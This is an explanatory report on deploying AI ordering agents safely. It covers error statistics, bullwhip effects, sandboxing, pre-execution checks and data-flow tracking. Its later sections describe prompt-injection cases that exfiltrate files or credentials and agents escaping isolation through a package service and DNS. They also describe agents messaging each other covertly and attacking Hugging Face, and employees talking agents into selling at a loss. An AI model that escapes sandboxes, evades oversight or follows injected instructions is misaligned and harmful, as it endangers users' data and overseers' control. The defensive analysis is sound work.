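At 400 orders a day, an error rate of 0.1% still means a bad order every two and a half days. Lowering the upper limit to 0.01% takes 30,000 clean orders, which is 75 days at full volume or about four years at 20 orders a day. One error among the 3,000 orders raises the limit to about 0.16%. The calculation also counts a bad order for $50 the same as one for $20,000.

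A company that restarts the count after each mistake will eventually collect 3,000 clean orders, even from an agent that is worse than the limit implies. The earlier errors belong in the calculation unless the company has removed their cause.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. All 400 orders in a day may depend on one stock file, one price list and one version of the model. A rough correction for such clustering is

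effective number of orders = n / (1 + (m − 1)c)

where n is the number of orders, m is the number that share a day and c is the correlation between errors on the same day. With n = 3,000, m = 400 and c = 0.05, the 3,000 orders are worth about 143 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to 2.1%. If errors always affect a whole day's orders together (c = 1), the company has only seven and a half observations, and the limit is about 33%.

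Language models may also repeat the same mistake each time they are asked. Long and colleagues had a model answer each ordering question 100 times and used the most common answer, but this didn't make the supply chain more stable. They attribute the failure to errors that the answers share, such as overlooking goods already on their way. If they are right, 100 matching answers are much weaker evidence than 100 independent checks.

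The 0.1% limit also applies only to conditions like those in the test. Three thousand error-free orders in June are weak evidence of how the model will perform at Christmas, and a new pack size or an updated model can suddenly make them irrelevant. Monitoring may detect such a change, but the limit no longer applies after it.

### Why orders swing more than demand

Some errors appear only when one company's orders become the next company's demand. In a supply chain, orders usually vary more than the customer demand behind them, and the swings grow with each step away from the customer. This *bullwhip effect* can occur without AI or careless staff.

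Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, studied how forecasting and delivery times contribute to it. Consider a shop that forecasts demand by averaging its last p days of sales. Each evening it orders enough to bring its stock, including goods on the way, up to a target of L times that average. Here L is the delivery time plus one day, so with L = 2, goods ordered on Monday evening arrive on Wednesday morning. The order replaces what the shop has just sold and adds any change in the target:

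order = (1 + L/p) × latest day's demand − (L/p) × demand p days earlier

If demand on different days is independent, the variances of the two terms add up:

order variance / demand variance = (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

With L = 2 and p = 4, this is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. Suppose the shop normally sells 100 units a day and one day sells 140. The four-day average rises by 10 and the target by 20, so the shop orders 160 from its supplier. Four days later, the busy day drops out of the average, the target falls by 20, and the shop orders 80.

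For shops that also hold safety stock based on how variable demand has been, the formula gives only the minimum ratio. *The Bullwhip Effect*, by Chen, Drezner and colleagues, assumes that the shop uses this ordering rule and a moving average, and that it can return surplus goods at no cost, since the formula sometimes produces a negative order. The paper reports similar results from simulations without free returns. If high demand tends to follow high demand, the amplification is smaller. If the shop never updates its target, its orders equal its sales and there is no amplification. A fixed target is therefore a good fallback for a few days, unless demand really has changed.

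The effect compounds further up the chain. By Simchi-Levi's formulas in *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information*, three companies in a row with L = 2 and p = 4 amplify the variance at least 15.6 times (2.5³) if each sees only its customer's orders. If all three use the shop's sales data, the figure is 8.5. A longer average reduces the amplification more. With p = 20, the ratio for a single company falls from 2.5 to 1.22, but the forecast then takes weeks to catch up with a real change.

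A language model doesn't follow this ordering rule, so the formula can't predict its behaviour. It also adds a source of variation that the formula leaves out, because it may place different orders in identical situations. Long and colleagues separate the two sources:

total order variance = variance caused by demand + average variance when demand is held fixed

Orders still varied between runs when customer demand was constant at four units a week, and they varied more at the factory than at the shop. Sharing sales data reduces the first term but not the second.

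### Language models in simulated supply chains

Long and colleagues tested language models on the Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s in which a retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory each decide how much to order. A unit in stock costs 0.50 a week and an unfilled order costs 1.00. Over 20 weeks, GPT-5 mini averaged a total cost of 2,142, a third below the 3,207 average of 11 student teams. But a few teams with very high costs raised the students' average, and seven of the 11 teams did better than 2,142. The best configuration, a small Qwen model with shared sales data and a budget cap, had a total cost of 652, lower than any team's.

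Costs also varied widely between runs. In 30 identical 25-week games, the supply chain run by GPT-5 mini cost 3,927 on average and 8,644 at worst. With the Qwen model and no spending cap, it cost 1,585 on average and 2,847 at worst. Limiting each agent's spending to twice total customer demand cut Qwen's average cost by 22% and its worst by 45%. The researchers knew total demand when they set that limit, but a company would have to estimate it. Further training on the costs of the whole chain lowered Qwen's average to 952. Training each agent only on its own costs made the chain perform worse than with no extra training.

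A model may be more useful alongside a conventional formula than in place of one. In *InventoryBench*, each problem concerns a single product, and some deliveries are late or never arrive. Using Gemini 3 Flash, Baek and colleagues measured a profit score of 0.445 for a standard ordering formula, 0.494 for the model alone and 0.538 for the model when it could accept or override the formula's suggestion. The model was better at detecting sudden shifts in demand and lost deliveries, while the formula was better at allowing for goods in transit and didn't treat random noise as a trend.

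They also ran a classroom experiment with 69 people. Participants who saw the combined recommendation and made the final decision scored 0.534, against 0.482 for the same system without them. Those who let the system order and gave it general guidance every four periods scored 0.464. Each participant managed one product at a time, so the result may not carry over to a buyer with 400 orders to approve.

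Joo and colleagues tested how newer models respond to warnings of a port closure. Their simulated supply chain has a retailer, wholesaler, importer and overseas factory, each run by a separate copy of the same model. A typhoon threatens the port between the factory and the importer. On day 11, every company is warned that the port has a 50% chance of closing. On day 15, the figure changes to 70% or 30%, and in half of all cases the port then closes for three days. Average demand is four units a day, so a closure holds up 12 units, and a proportionate response to the first warning is for the importer to order six extra units (0.5 × 12). The researchers ran each model on ten patterns of demand, with and without warnings.

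| Model | Cost in normal weather, compared with a fixed-target rule | Extra orders when the risk rose to 70% (proportionate response = 1) | Change in cost per run from receiving warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +4% | 0.89 | +17.0 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | +16% | 1.84 | +26.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +44% | 3.34 | +61.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +77% | 2.36 | +169.4 |

Accurate information about the risk raised the average cost of each of the four chains, but the increase was statistically significant only for the two Claude models. All the models ran at a low reasoning setting and might do better at a higher one.

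Part of the problem was that companies with no direct link to the port also stocked up. The retailer and wholesaler drained the importer's stock just before it needed a reserve. The same thing happened when Joo and colleagues replaced the models with a simple rule. A proportionate reserve at the importer alone left the average cost almost unchanged, but the same kind of reserve at all four companies raised it by 62.8 per run. Each order looks sensible to the company that places it, so a distributor that tested its own agent alone, on past data or in shadow mode, could not detect the problem.

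### Real shops

In live experiments, the agent also deals with people who want something from it. Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage stock and prices for a small shop made up of a fridge, some baskets and a payment tablet. Anthropic reported that the shop lost money over time and that employees talked the agent into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. In the second phase, a newer model ran the shop and an AI "chief executive" supervised it. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, according to The Decoder. Because both changes were made together, it is unclear from these figures how much the supervisor contributed.

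PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes a similar shop in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where journalists persuaded the agent to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its inventory. Shadow mode would also have missed this, because people have no reason to haggle with an agent when they won't be charged the prices it sets.

In April 2026 Andon Labs put an agent built on Google's Gemini in charge of a Stockholm café, with a budget of $21,000 and human baristas. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported about a month later that the café had taken $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000. The agent had arranged permits, electricity and supplier accounts with little difficulty. It had also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used.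 On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it failed to order any in time. Three days after that report, *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (PYMNTS, 2026) was much more positive. It is too early to call the business a success or a failure, because the spending included one-off set-up costs and there was no human-run café to compare it with.

The ordering mistakes are easier to judge. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs said the agent forgot its past orders once they no longer fit in the text it could read at one time. A larger memory might help, but so would a program that showed the agent its open orders and current stock before every purchase.

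## What can a sandbox keep an agent from reaching?

An output contract governs the orders an agent sends, but many agents also run code. To read a supplier's price list, the distributor's agent might write a short program that extracts the prices from a spreadsheet. The computer running it may also hold customer records, other employees' files and the passwords of whoever set the agent up. If a hidden instruction in the spreadsheet leads the agent to copy those files, a spending ceiling in the purchasing system won't prevent it, but a sandbox can by putting the files out of the agent's reach.

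Methods of isolation differ mainly in how much of the host's *kernel* the agent's code can use, and the strength of a sandbox depends largely on this. The host is the computer on which the sandbox runs, and the kernel is the core of its operating system. The kernel controls memory, files and network connections, which programs use by sending it requests known as system calls. A bug in the kernel can let a program take more than its permissions allow.

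### From process limits to virtual machines

| Method, weakest first | What the agent's code shares with the host | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system process limits | The kernel, and any files the rules leave open | Someone has to fit the rules to each program |
| Container | The kernel | Set-up time that is long for very short jobs |
| User-space kernel, such as gVisor | The hardware, and indirectly a small part of the kernel | Slower file access, and some programs don't run |
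| Virtual machine | The hardware, through a controlling program | Reserved memory and a second operating system to start |

Process limits are rules that Linux or another operating system applies to a running program, such as which folders it may open and which system calls it may make. They add almost no delay. *Sandlock* (2026) presents a tool of this kind with a target start-up time under 10 milliseconds, because an agent may run many scripts that each take only 50 milliseconds. But the host's kernel both enforces the rules and handles the agent's requests. gVisor's introduction to its security design describes such a program as "only one system call away from host compromise". There may also be no safe set of rules for a program that needs a broad or risky system call.

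A container packages a program with its own files and gives it a private view of the system. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes the two Linux features behind this. Namespaces give a group of programs its own file system, user accounts and network, and control groups limit the resources the group can use. All containers on a machine share one kernel, so a kernel bug that affects one container affects all of them (Ghosh, *Tracekit Box*, 2026).

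gVisor is open-source software that puts a second kernel between the agent's code and the host. This kernel runs as an ordinary program, handles the agent's system calls itself and makes only a restricted set of calls to the host. To break out, an attacker has to defeat both kernels, which have no code in common. *Caging the Agents* (2026), an account of agents in healthcare, puts the cost at 2 to 5 milliseconds per new connection and roughly 20% to 40% on sequential file reads. Neither matters much when the model takes between half a second and three seconds to reply. The gVisor project warns of poor performance in programs that make many system calls, and a program can't use any kernel feature that gVisor has not rebuilt.

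A virtual machine runs a complete operating system with its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor controls its access to the hardware. gVisor's developers call this the gold standard of isolation but say that it has high overhead, because the host sets aside memory for each machine and starts a full copy of Linux. Lighter versions have reduced that overhead. Firecracker, which Ghosh uses, starts in the low hundreds of milliseconds, fast enough to give every job its own machine. To compare convenience, *SideKernel* (2026) ran 23 tests of what a user could do inside five sandbox products for coding agents. Two products passed 19 tests and the other three passed 12, although some of those three were designed for other uses.

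Even a virtual machine may not contain a model that is skilled at hacking. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes a tester of GPT 5.6-Cyber who concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine "is not enough to contain a modern, cyber-capable AI agent". Even harmless-looking features such as a display gave the model more code to attack. gVisor's *Security Model* similarly warns against assuming that virtualisation alone makes a system safer. A well-configured container is probably enough for an ordering agent that misreads a spreadsheet. The stronger methods matter more when the agent installs unfamiliar software or reads material from strangers.

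The deployer also has to decide which parts of the agent go inside the sandbox. Red Hat, a software company that sells such a platform, studied more than 20 sandbox products and found three approaches. Some products enclose the whole agent. Others keep the model and its planning outside, and send tool calls and code to disposable sandboxes that hold no credentials. The rest isolate only the code the agent writes, and leave the agent on the deployer's system with full access to credentials. Red Hat considers this last approach a reasonable start but advises against it for agents with access to production systems. Under this approach, an injected instruction could make the distributor's agent misuse its purchasing token without running any code.

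### Files, connections and credentials

A sandbox with no files or connections would be safe, but an agent couldn't do useful work in it. The deployer gives the agent access to a folder by *mounting* it, which makes the folder visible inside the sandbox. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, offers three modes: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deletion. The distributor could mount its price lists read-only and give the agent a separate folder for its own work. Shortcuts are a common problem because a shortcut inside an approved folder can point to a file elsewhere. The software has to work out where the shortcut leads before checking whether that location is allowed.

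Ghosh's system, *Tracekit Box*, works on a copy of the project folder and leaves out files that usually hold passwords or keys. It returns the agent's changes as a list, and a separate program that the agent cannot reach decides on each file before the original folder changes.

An exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why such files should stay out of an agent's reach. A researcher persuaded an employee to paste instructions into Claude Code. They included ordinary set-up steps and a request to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Limiting either the agent's file access or its network access would have stopped the leak, no matter who typed the request.

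The usual network limit is an *allowlist*, which names the destinations the sandbox may contact and blocks all others. The distributor's list might contain the purchasing system and a few suppliers' sites. However, a permitted name can lead to a forbidden address. In *Tracekit Box*, the virtual machine has no network card, and all traffic passes through a program on the host. That program looks up each name, rejects internal addresses and connects only to the address it has checked. If a destination is not on the list, the connection can wait up to two minutes for a person to approve it.

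Operators can also believe that a limit is in place when it isn't. *Sandman* (2026) describes a production service that runs sandboxes for training agents. In a live check, all six sandboxes labelled as having no outbound access reached the internet, because only one modified version of the software installed the block. In another check, an unrelated program ran commands inside sandboxes that did have the block, because nobody had restricted incoming connections. With guards in both directions, the median time to create a sandbox rose from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds. That delay would hardly affect the distributor. It could find a missing guard by trying a forbidden connection from inside the sandbox after every change.

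Credentials can stay outside the sandbox. In *Tracekit Box*, the agent holds a placeholder instead of the real purchasing token. When the agent sends a request to the purchasing system, the program on the host replaces the placeholder with the token. It makes this swap only for named destinations and in one field of the request, and it removes the token from any reply. The agent therefore can't leak the token, but it can still place any order the token allows. Ghosh states explicitly that the system restricts which destinations the agent may contact but does not evaluate what the agent sends them.

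### Three designs from one developer

In May 2026 Anthropic described how it isolates three of its own products. The designs differ because their users do.

| Product | Isolation | What the agent can reach |
|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, when it runs code | A temporary gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | Files in that session, and none on the user's computer |
| Claude Code | Process limits on the user's computer | Most files for reading, the project folder for writing, and no network by default |
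| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine on the user's computer | Folders that the user selects |

The temporary container puts the least at risk, but it also limits useful work the most, because nothing carries over to the next session. Claude Code needs access to the user's files and programming tools to be useful. Its users are mostly developers, who can judge whether a command is safe, so they can approve exceptions to the sandbox. The sandbox also reduced approval requests by 84%. Cowork is for office workers. Anthropic decided that it could not expect them to assess commands, so it gave them a fixed boundary.

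At first the entire agent ran inside Cowork's virtual machine, so the product was unusable if the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's planning outside the machine but kept code execution inside, so Claude can now respond and help find the fault if the machine fails to start. The company says the change had minimal impact on security because the virtual machine still restricts the files and connections available to the code.

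Several failures occurred at points the designers had not treated as part of the boundary. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a downloaded project run code before the user had agreed to trust its folder. The program read the project's settings during start-up, and those settings could contain commands. Anthropic fixed the flaws by delaying the reading of these settings until the user had agreed.

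A more instructive failure involved an approved destination. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so the allowlist included them. A third party showed that a file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter let the traffic through because the destination was on the allowlist.

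Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry grants every function available at that destination, and it added a second filter that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token. The distributor would face the same problem with a file-sharing site that a supplier uses for price lists, since anyone can open an account there and receive uploads. For a supplier's site, the distributor could allow downloads and block uploads, but its filter would have to decrypt any encrypted requests to tell the two apart.

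Anthropic had built the faulty filter itself, while the standard hypervisors, system-call filters and gVisor did not fail. The company advises others to be wary of custom components because widely used ones have survived far more attacks. This is sound advice for the isolation layer, but it helps less with the rules that connect that layer to a particular business, which a deployer usually has to write.

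Isolation can also keep security teams from seeing what an agent does. Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors each computer for signs of an attack. On a computer running Cowork, this software can detect that a virtual machine is running but cannot inspect what happens inside it. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. gVisor has a monitoring feature that can help detect an intruder inside the sandbox. A deployer that needs live detection should work out how to get it before choosing a virtual machine, because the security team may otherwise refuse to allow the agent.

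### What third-party tools bring in

A tool from another company brings both code and content into the agent's environment. The code may be malicious or faulty, and the content may contain a prompt injection even when the code is sound. For example, a connector to GitHub, a site where programmers share projects, can pass code review and every malware check and still deliver a page with hidden instructions.

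A deployer can read the code of a tool that runs on its own computers and pin it, which means fixing the exact version until someone deliberately updates it. But the operator of a remote tool can change what it does at any time after the deployer has approved it. The defence that worked for Wang and colleagues tied approval to a fingerprint of the tool's description, so it would not catch an operator who changed a remote tool's code and left its description alone.

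Local tools carry a different risk because they can run outside the sandbox. Anthropic moved Cowork's local tools out of the virtual machine because they were hard to audit there, broke when the virtual machine updated and sometimes needed to work with a database on the user's computer. They now run like any other installed software, and administrators decide which ones to permit. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* warns that a sandbox no longer gives complete protection if the agent can use helper tools outside it. A pinned local tool is predictable but may be able to reach more than the agent that calls it. Remote tools have no direct access to the user's computer, but the deployer loses control of whatever the agent sends them.

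Anthropic recommends first trying an unreviewed remote tool on fake data, in a place where it could do little damage. The company also has a small, fast model inspect what a tool returns before the main model reads it. This adds delay and misses some attacks, but Anthropic prefers it to a later review because a leak caused by an injected instruction appears in the log only as a successful, authorised request.

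### Shared services and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing cybersecurity tests left their isolated test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, much of the weakness lay in a service the agents were allowed to use. The agents had no direct internet access but needed software packages for their tasks, so OpenAI let them fetch these from an internal package service. Their main route out was this service, which could reach the internet and which many test runs accessed with the same credentials.

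Agents that OpenAI had meant to work alone also used the shared service to leave each other messages. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI asked to investigate, counted about 1,200 participating agents and 70,000 messages, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). About 700 of those agents later took part in the attack.

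The package service was a third-party product, which qualifies Anthropic's advice about standard components. The components that held at Anthropic, such as hypervisors, were built for isolation. A package service is built to distribute software, but OpenAI was relying on it as part of a security boundary. gVisor's developers warn in their security documentation that an attacker doesn't need to break out of a container if a vulnerable service is within reach. The distributor could make a similar mistake with much simpler technology. If two separately isolated agents can both edit the notes on a supplier's record, a bad instruction can pass from one to the other.

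OpenAI had also run the tests without the system prompts, safety classifiers and automatic review of risky actions that it uses in its public products, because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its monitoring of the models' written reasoning did not cover these tests either. OpenAI later found that its production set-up for ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same tests more than a hundredfold. Although OpenAI was measuring its own product after the fact, the result suggests that the incident is a poor guide to how often a commercial agent would behave this way. The danger of a shared service, however, doesn't depend on these safeguards being absent.

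After the incident, OpenAI removed the package service from this research environment and began requiring high-risk code to run in virtual machines. It limited that code's network access in two independent places, the sandbox and the surrounding infrastructure, so that a single fault should not open a path to the internet. Other controls are meant to stop a compromised program from changing its own network limits. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the remaining shared services.

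On 20 September, after the first round of changes, an agent without permission to use the internet sent queries to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, the service that translates website names into network addresses. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI acknowledged a gap in its network restrictions and halted training again. Name lookup, like the package service, is a background function that designers easily forget to count as a connection. Ghosh cites this incident as a reason for allowing no name lookups from inside the sandbox.

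By 23 October OpenAI had built offline environments for training and testing, and had set its strongest models to attack them. The models' findings, reported in OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. Few deployers could afford such a test, but they can still attack a boundary before relying on it.

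### Attempts and boundaries

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, separates the agent's part in such an incident from the environment's. On any one attempt at a task, the chance of an action taking effect outside the agent's permitted scope is

e = a × b

where a is the chance that the agent tries such an action and b is the chance that the environment lets it succeed. Training mostly lowers a, and isolation mostly lowers b. Over a limit of K attempts, if the chances stay constant, the probability of an escape is

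(e / h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

where h is the chance that an attempt ends the run in any way, whether the agent finishes, stops safely or escapes.

Suppose an agent faces a task that it can't complete by permitted means. It tries something forbidden on 10% of its attempts, and the sandbox fails to block 1% of these, so each attempt has a 0.1% chance of escape. If the agent never gives up, the probability of an escape within 1,000 attempts is 63%. A sandbox that fails one-tenth as often reduces this to about 10%. With the original sandbox, an agent that stops safely on 1% of attempts has about a 9% chance of escape. A sandbox that looks strong in a single test can therefore be weak against an agent that keeps trying, and any sandbox is more effective when the agent can give up. Real agents may escape more often than this calculation suggests, because they can learn from each failure and pass on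 what they find.

Bouke also reviewed 22 incidents and found that the environment had let an out-of-scope effect through in 20 of them. In 19, an environment that was supposed to be isolated had open outbound access. These figures suggest checking outbound connections first. Like other incident counts, they can't show how often sandboxes fail, because the reports omit how many attempts the boundary blocked. Only one of the 22 incidents happened in ordinary deployment. The rest happened during developers' and researchers' tests and training runs.

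### Access granted on purpose

Even a sandbox with no gaps lets an agent misuse whatever is inside it. According to gVisor's documentation, an intruder who takes over a sandboxed program keeps all the access the operator gave the sandbox. A compromised Cowork agent could still damage the files in the folder the user chose. Replit's agent could have deleted the same records from inside a virtual machine if it had the password to the live database.

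A deployer can reduce this risk by giving an agent less access. Anthropic notes that a company can use an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can write to the live system. The distributor's forecasting agent only reads sales records, so its sandbox doesn't need the purchasing token. The ordering agent does need the token to place orders. If it confuses cases with single units, the sandbox won't block the resulting $15,000 order, because the order goes to an approved destination with a valid token. Stopping it requires a check on the order itself.

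## How can an action be checked before it takes effect?

Suppose a distributor's agent needs 50 bottles of olive oil at $25 each but orders 50 cases of twelve. The $15,000 order gets past the sandbox, but a pre-execution check can stop it before it reaches the purchasing system.

### One order, step by step

The check first identifies who is making the request. The request carries a credential for the agent and the name of the buyer it is working for, and the check confirms that both may place orders. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026), a draft standard for approving agents' actions, verifies the agent's identity, then its permission for this kind of action, and then applies the policy. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a check that runs quick tests, such as those for format, rate limits and known attack patterns, before one that needs a language model.

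Next, the check reads every argument in the request. Good and bad orders both use the same tool, "create purchase order", so the check has to examine the quantity, unit, supplier and delivery note. Attackers can also hide text in fields nested inside other fields. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents an open-source check that extracts text from up to 32 levels of nesting and treats anything deeper as suspicious. The distributor's check should calculate the order's value from the price list, because the agent may have filled in the wrong total.

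The check then fetches the relevant state from the distributor's own records: weekly sales of 50 bottles, no open orders for oil, and the amount spent so far today. The same request can be harmless or harmful depending on such facts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an example from software. Auto mode, which reviews the coding agent's commands in place of the user, now looks up whether a code repository is public before the agent sends code there.

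Finally, the check applies the policy. The order is for 600 bottles, or twelve weeks' sales, and the distributor escalates any order above four weeks' sales. The agent pauses while a buyer compares the two figures and corrects the unit. Aegis holds such a request for up to five minutes. The distributor has to decide what happens if nobody answers. Blocking the order is safer, since olive oil can wait. If the check allows an order, it should forward exactly what it examined. Fernandez's protocol issues a single-use token for each approved action, so one approval can't release two orders.

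### What a guarantee requires

For this kind of check to guarantee that the agent follows the policy, every path to the purchasing system must pass through the check, and the agent must be unable to alter it. The guarantee is useful only if the policy is right.

An agent can bypass a check in ways that are easy to overlook. For example, if it has a web browser logged in to the purchasing system, it can place an order without calling the tool that the check monitors. Aegis attaches to the software libraries through which agents call tools, and Yuan and colleagues state that it offers no defence against a program that contacts the tool directly. Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, classifies connections by whether they can stop an action. Code inside the agent's program or a hook that runs before each tool call can stop one, but an observer that receives records afterwards can't,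 even if its screen shows a column headed "approved". The most reliable arrangement for the distributor is to give the purchasing token only to the check, so that the purchasing system rejects orders from anywhere else.

Users also bypass approval checks for convenience. Anthropic found that by June 2026 nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python to run, and such a program can do almost anything. Auto mode ignores these broad rules while it is on.

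The distributor can keep the agent from altering the check by running the check under a separate account and denying the agent write access to the policy. The records the policy relies on need the same protection, because an agent that can edit the sales figures can make twelve weeks' stock look like one week's.

The hardest condition to establish is that the policy is right. *Tether* (2026) describes a partial answer for policies whose decisions depend on earlier actions. The policy's writer states what must never happen, such as secret data reaching the agent, and a language model tries to write a proof that no sequence of permitted actions leads there. The proof checker Lean verifies the result, so a mistake by the model can't produce a false guarantee. But a proof covers only the dangers that someone stated, and it can't establish that $20,000 is a sensible ceiling. It also assumes that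 tools behave as documented. *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that tool descriptions may omit side effects, and its method examines a tool's source code and behaviour before allowing the tool to be used.

### Limits that need a memory

The distributor's policy might look like this in pseudocode:

```
when an agent asks to create an order:
    limit      = lower of the agent's limit and the buyer's limit
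    value      = quantity × price from our own price list
    item_total = value of this item ordered in the last 24 hours
    day_total  = value of everything ordered today
                 (both totals include unconfirmed orders)

    if any field or record is missing            → block
    if supplier is not on the approved list      → block
    if value > limit                             → block
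    if day_total + value > 2,500,000             → block
    if item_total + value > 20,000               → escalate
    if quantity > 4 weeks' average sales         → escalate
    otherwise → add value to both totals, then allow
```

If a hurried buyer splits a $60,000 order into four $15,000 orders, a limit on single orders allows all four because it checks each one separately. A check on the running total for the item catches the split. The second order would bring that total to $30,000, so the check sends it to a person. The buyer could still avoid the check by placing one order a day for four days. A longer window would catch this, but it would also interrupt more ordinary restocking.

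The total checked against a spending limit has to include orders that the supplier has not yet confirmed. The check in *Trident* (2026) updates its memory only after a tool succeeds, and the event log in *APPA* (2026) leaves out actions whose outcome is uncertain. Both methods work well for a rule such as "reply only after reading the message". But a spending total kept this way would omit an order whose confirmation was lost, and two orders arriving together could both be approved against the same outdated total. Reserving the money before releasing the order avoids both problems.

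Fernandez showed the value of memory with 500 financial requests, each valid on its own. A check without memory approved all 500. When the same scoring also used a record of earlier requests, the check let two run without review, escalated the next few and refused everything after the eleventh. A check without memory has to treat identical requests identically, so the first result was inevitable, and the test doesn't measure how often such sequences occur in practice. The distributor places 400 legitimate orders a day and would soon have to loosen these thresholds. Fernandez also found that an attacker who knows the scoring formula can stay below its limits, and that each agent is allowed two requests without review, so ten agents get twenty. A company-wide limit therefore needs a total that all the company's agents share.

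### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

The theory behind such rules is older than language models. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it before it breaks a rule. It describes their rules as *security automata*, which are sets of states with the steps allowed in each. Its simplest example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The automaton starts in a "no file read" state, where sending is allowed. Reading a file moves it to a second state, where sending is not allowed, so the monitor halts the program if it tries to send. The distributor's running totals are states in the same sense, although there are far more of them.

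Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. Formally, if a sequence of steps σ breaks a safety property P, there is a step i after which no continuation τ can repair the damage:

σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every τ, σ[1…i]τ ∉ P

A daily spending limit fits this definition because once the agent's orders exceed it, no later action can undo the violation. A requirement that the shop always gets its bread eventually does not fit, since a late order could still arrive after any delay. The check can block a bad order but can't make the agent place a good one, which is another reason to have a fallback for missed orders. *More Enforceable Security Policies* extends the theory to monitors that can drop a single action without halting the program, or insert actions of their own. Most checks on agents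 work by dropping single actions, so one rejected order doesn't end the day's restocking.

Schneider also showed that two monitors can be combined by requiring the agent to satisfy both. The finance department can maintain the spending rules and the food safety team can maintain the supplier list without understanding each other's work. However, every extra rule can also stop legitimate orders.

### Policies written for each task

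The distributor's agent has one job, so the distributor's staff can write its policy once, but a general assistant needs different permissions for different tasks. It needs to make a payment if a user asks it to refund whoever sent them money last week, but not if the user asks it to summarise an inbox. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a language model write a new policy for every task. That model reads only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so a malicious email can't influence it. For the refund, the policy requires the agent to list past transactions first, and then permits a payment only to a sender and for an amount on that list.

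Four models completed at most a few percent fewer tasks with Sapien than without it. To test security, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker completely controlled the agent, and checked whether the policy would permit any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's aim. The policies ruled out 93–95% of the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, and 62–85% of those in Toolathlon, which has longer tasks. On Toolathlon, a plain list of permitted tools stopped about half as many. Enough attacks remain to matter for payments, and a vague request produces a broad policy that nobody reviews.

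### Restricting actions by where their inputs came from

A supplier's price list might contain a hidden instruction to change the supplier's bank details. *Data-flow tracking* labels each piece of data with its source and restricts what the agent may do with anything derived from it. For example, it could let the agent take prices from the supplier's file but bank details only from the finance department's records.

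A monitor of Schneider's kind cannot exactly enforce the rule that one piece of data must not influence another, because influence depends on what the agent would have done with different data. Practical systems enforce a stricter rule that treats everything computed from an untrusted source as untrusted, so they also block some harmless actions.

CaMeL, one of the best-known designs, divides the work between two models. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program, such as one that opens the price list, extracts the price of oil and creates an order. A second model reads the price list but can't call any tools. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and can refuse a tool call on that basis. The hidden line might corrupt the price that the second model extracts, but it can't add a step that changes the bank details, because the program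 was complete before the second model read the price list. A false price can still affect a choice already in the program, such as whether to double the order when oil is cheap.

This protection reduces the number of tasks that agents complete. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, in which one agent delegates professional work to four others. With CaMeL, the share of tasks completed fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. One difficulty is that the planning model has to write code for a tool's output before anyone has seen it. The researchers had already added descriptions of the output formats, and they switched off rules about the data itself, so the drop could be larger in a stricter deployment. It may be smaller for the distributor,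 since restocking follows the same steps every day and a programmer could write the plan once.

In a separate test with 949 attack attempts per model, CaMeL reduced the average success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of that reduction came from two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so for that model the test found no security benefit to offset the lost tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that attackers who adapt to a model succeed more often than this fixed set of attacks. Tracking of this kind also worked well in the ROGUE-AI replications. It is easiest to justify for actions such as payments, where one successful attack is expensive.

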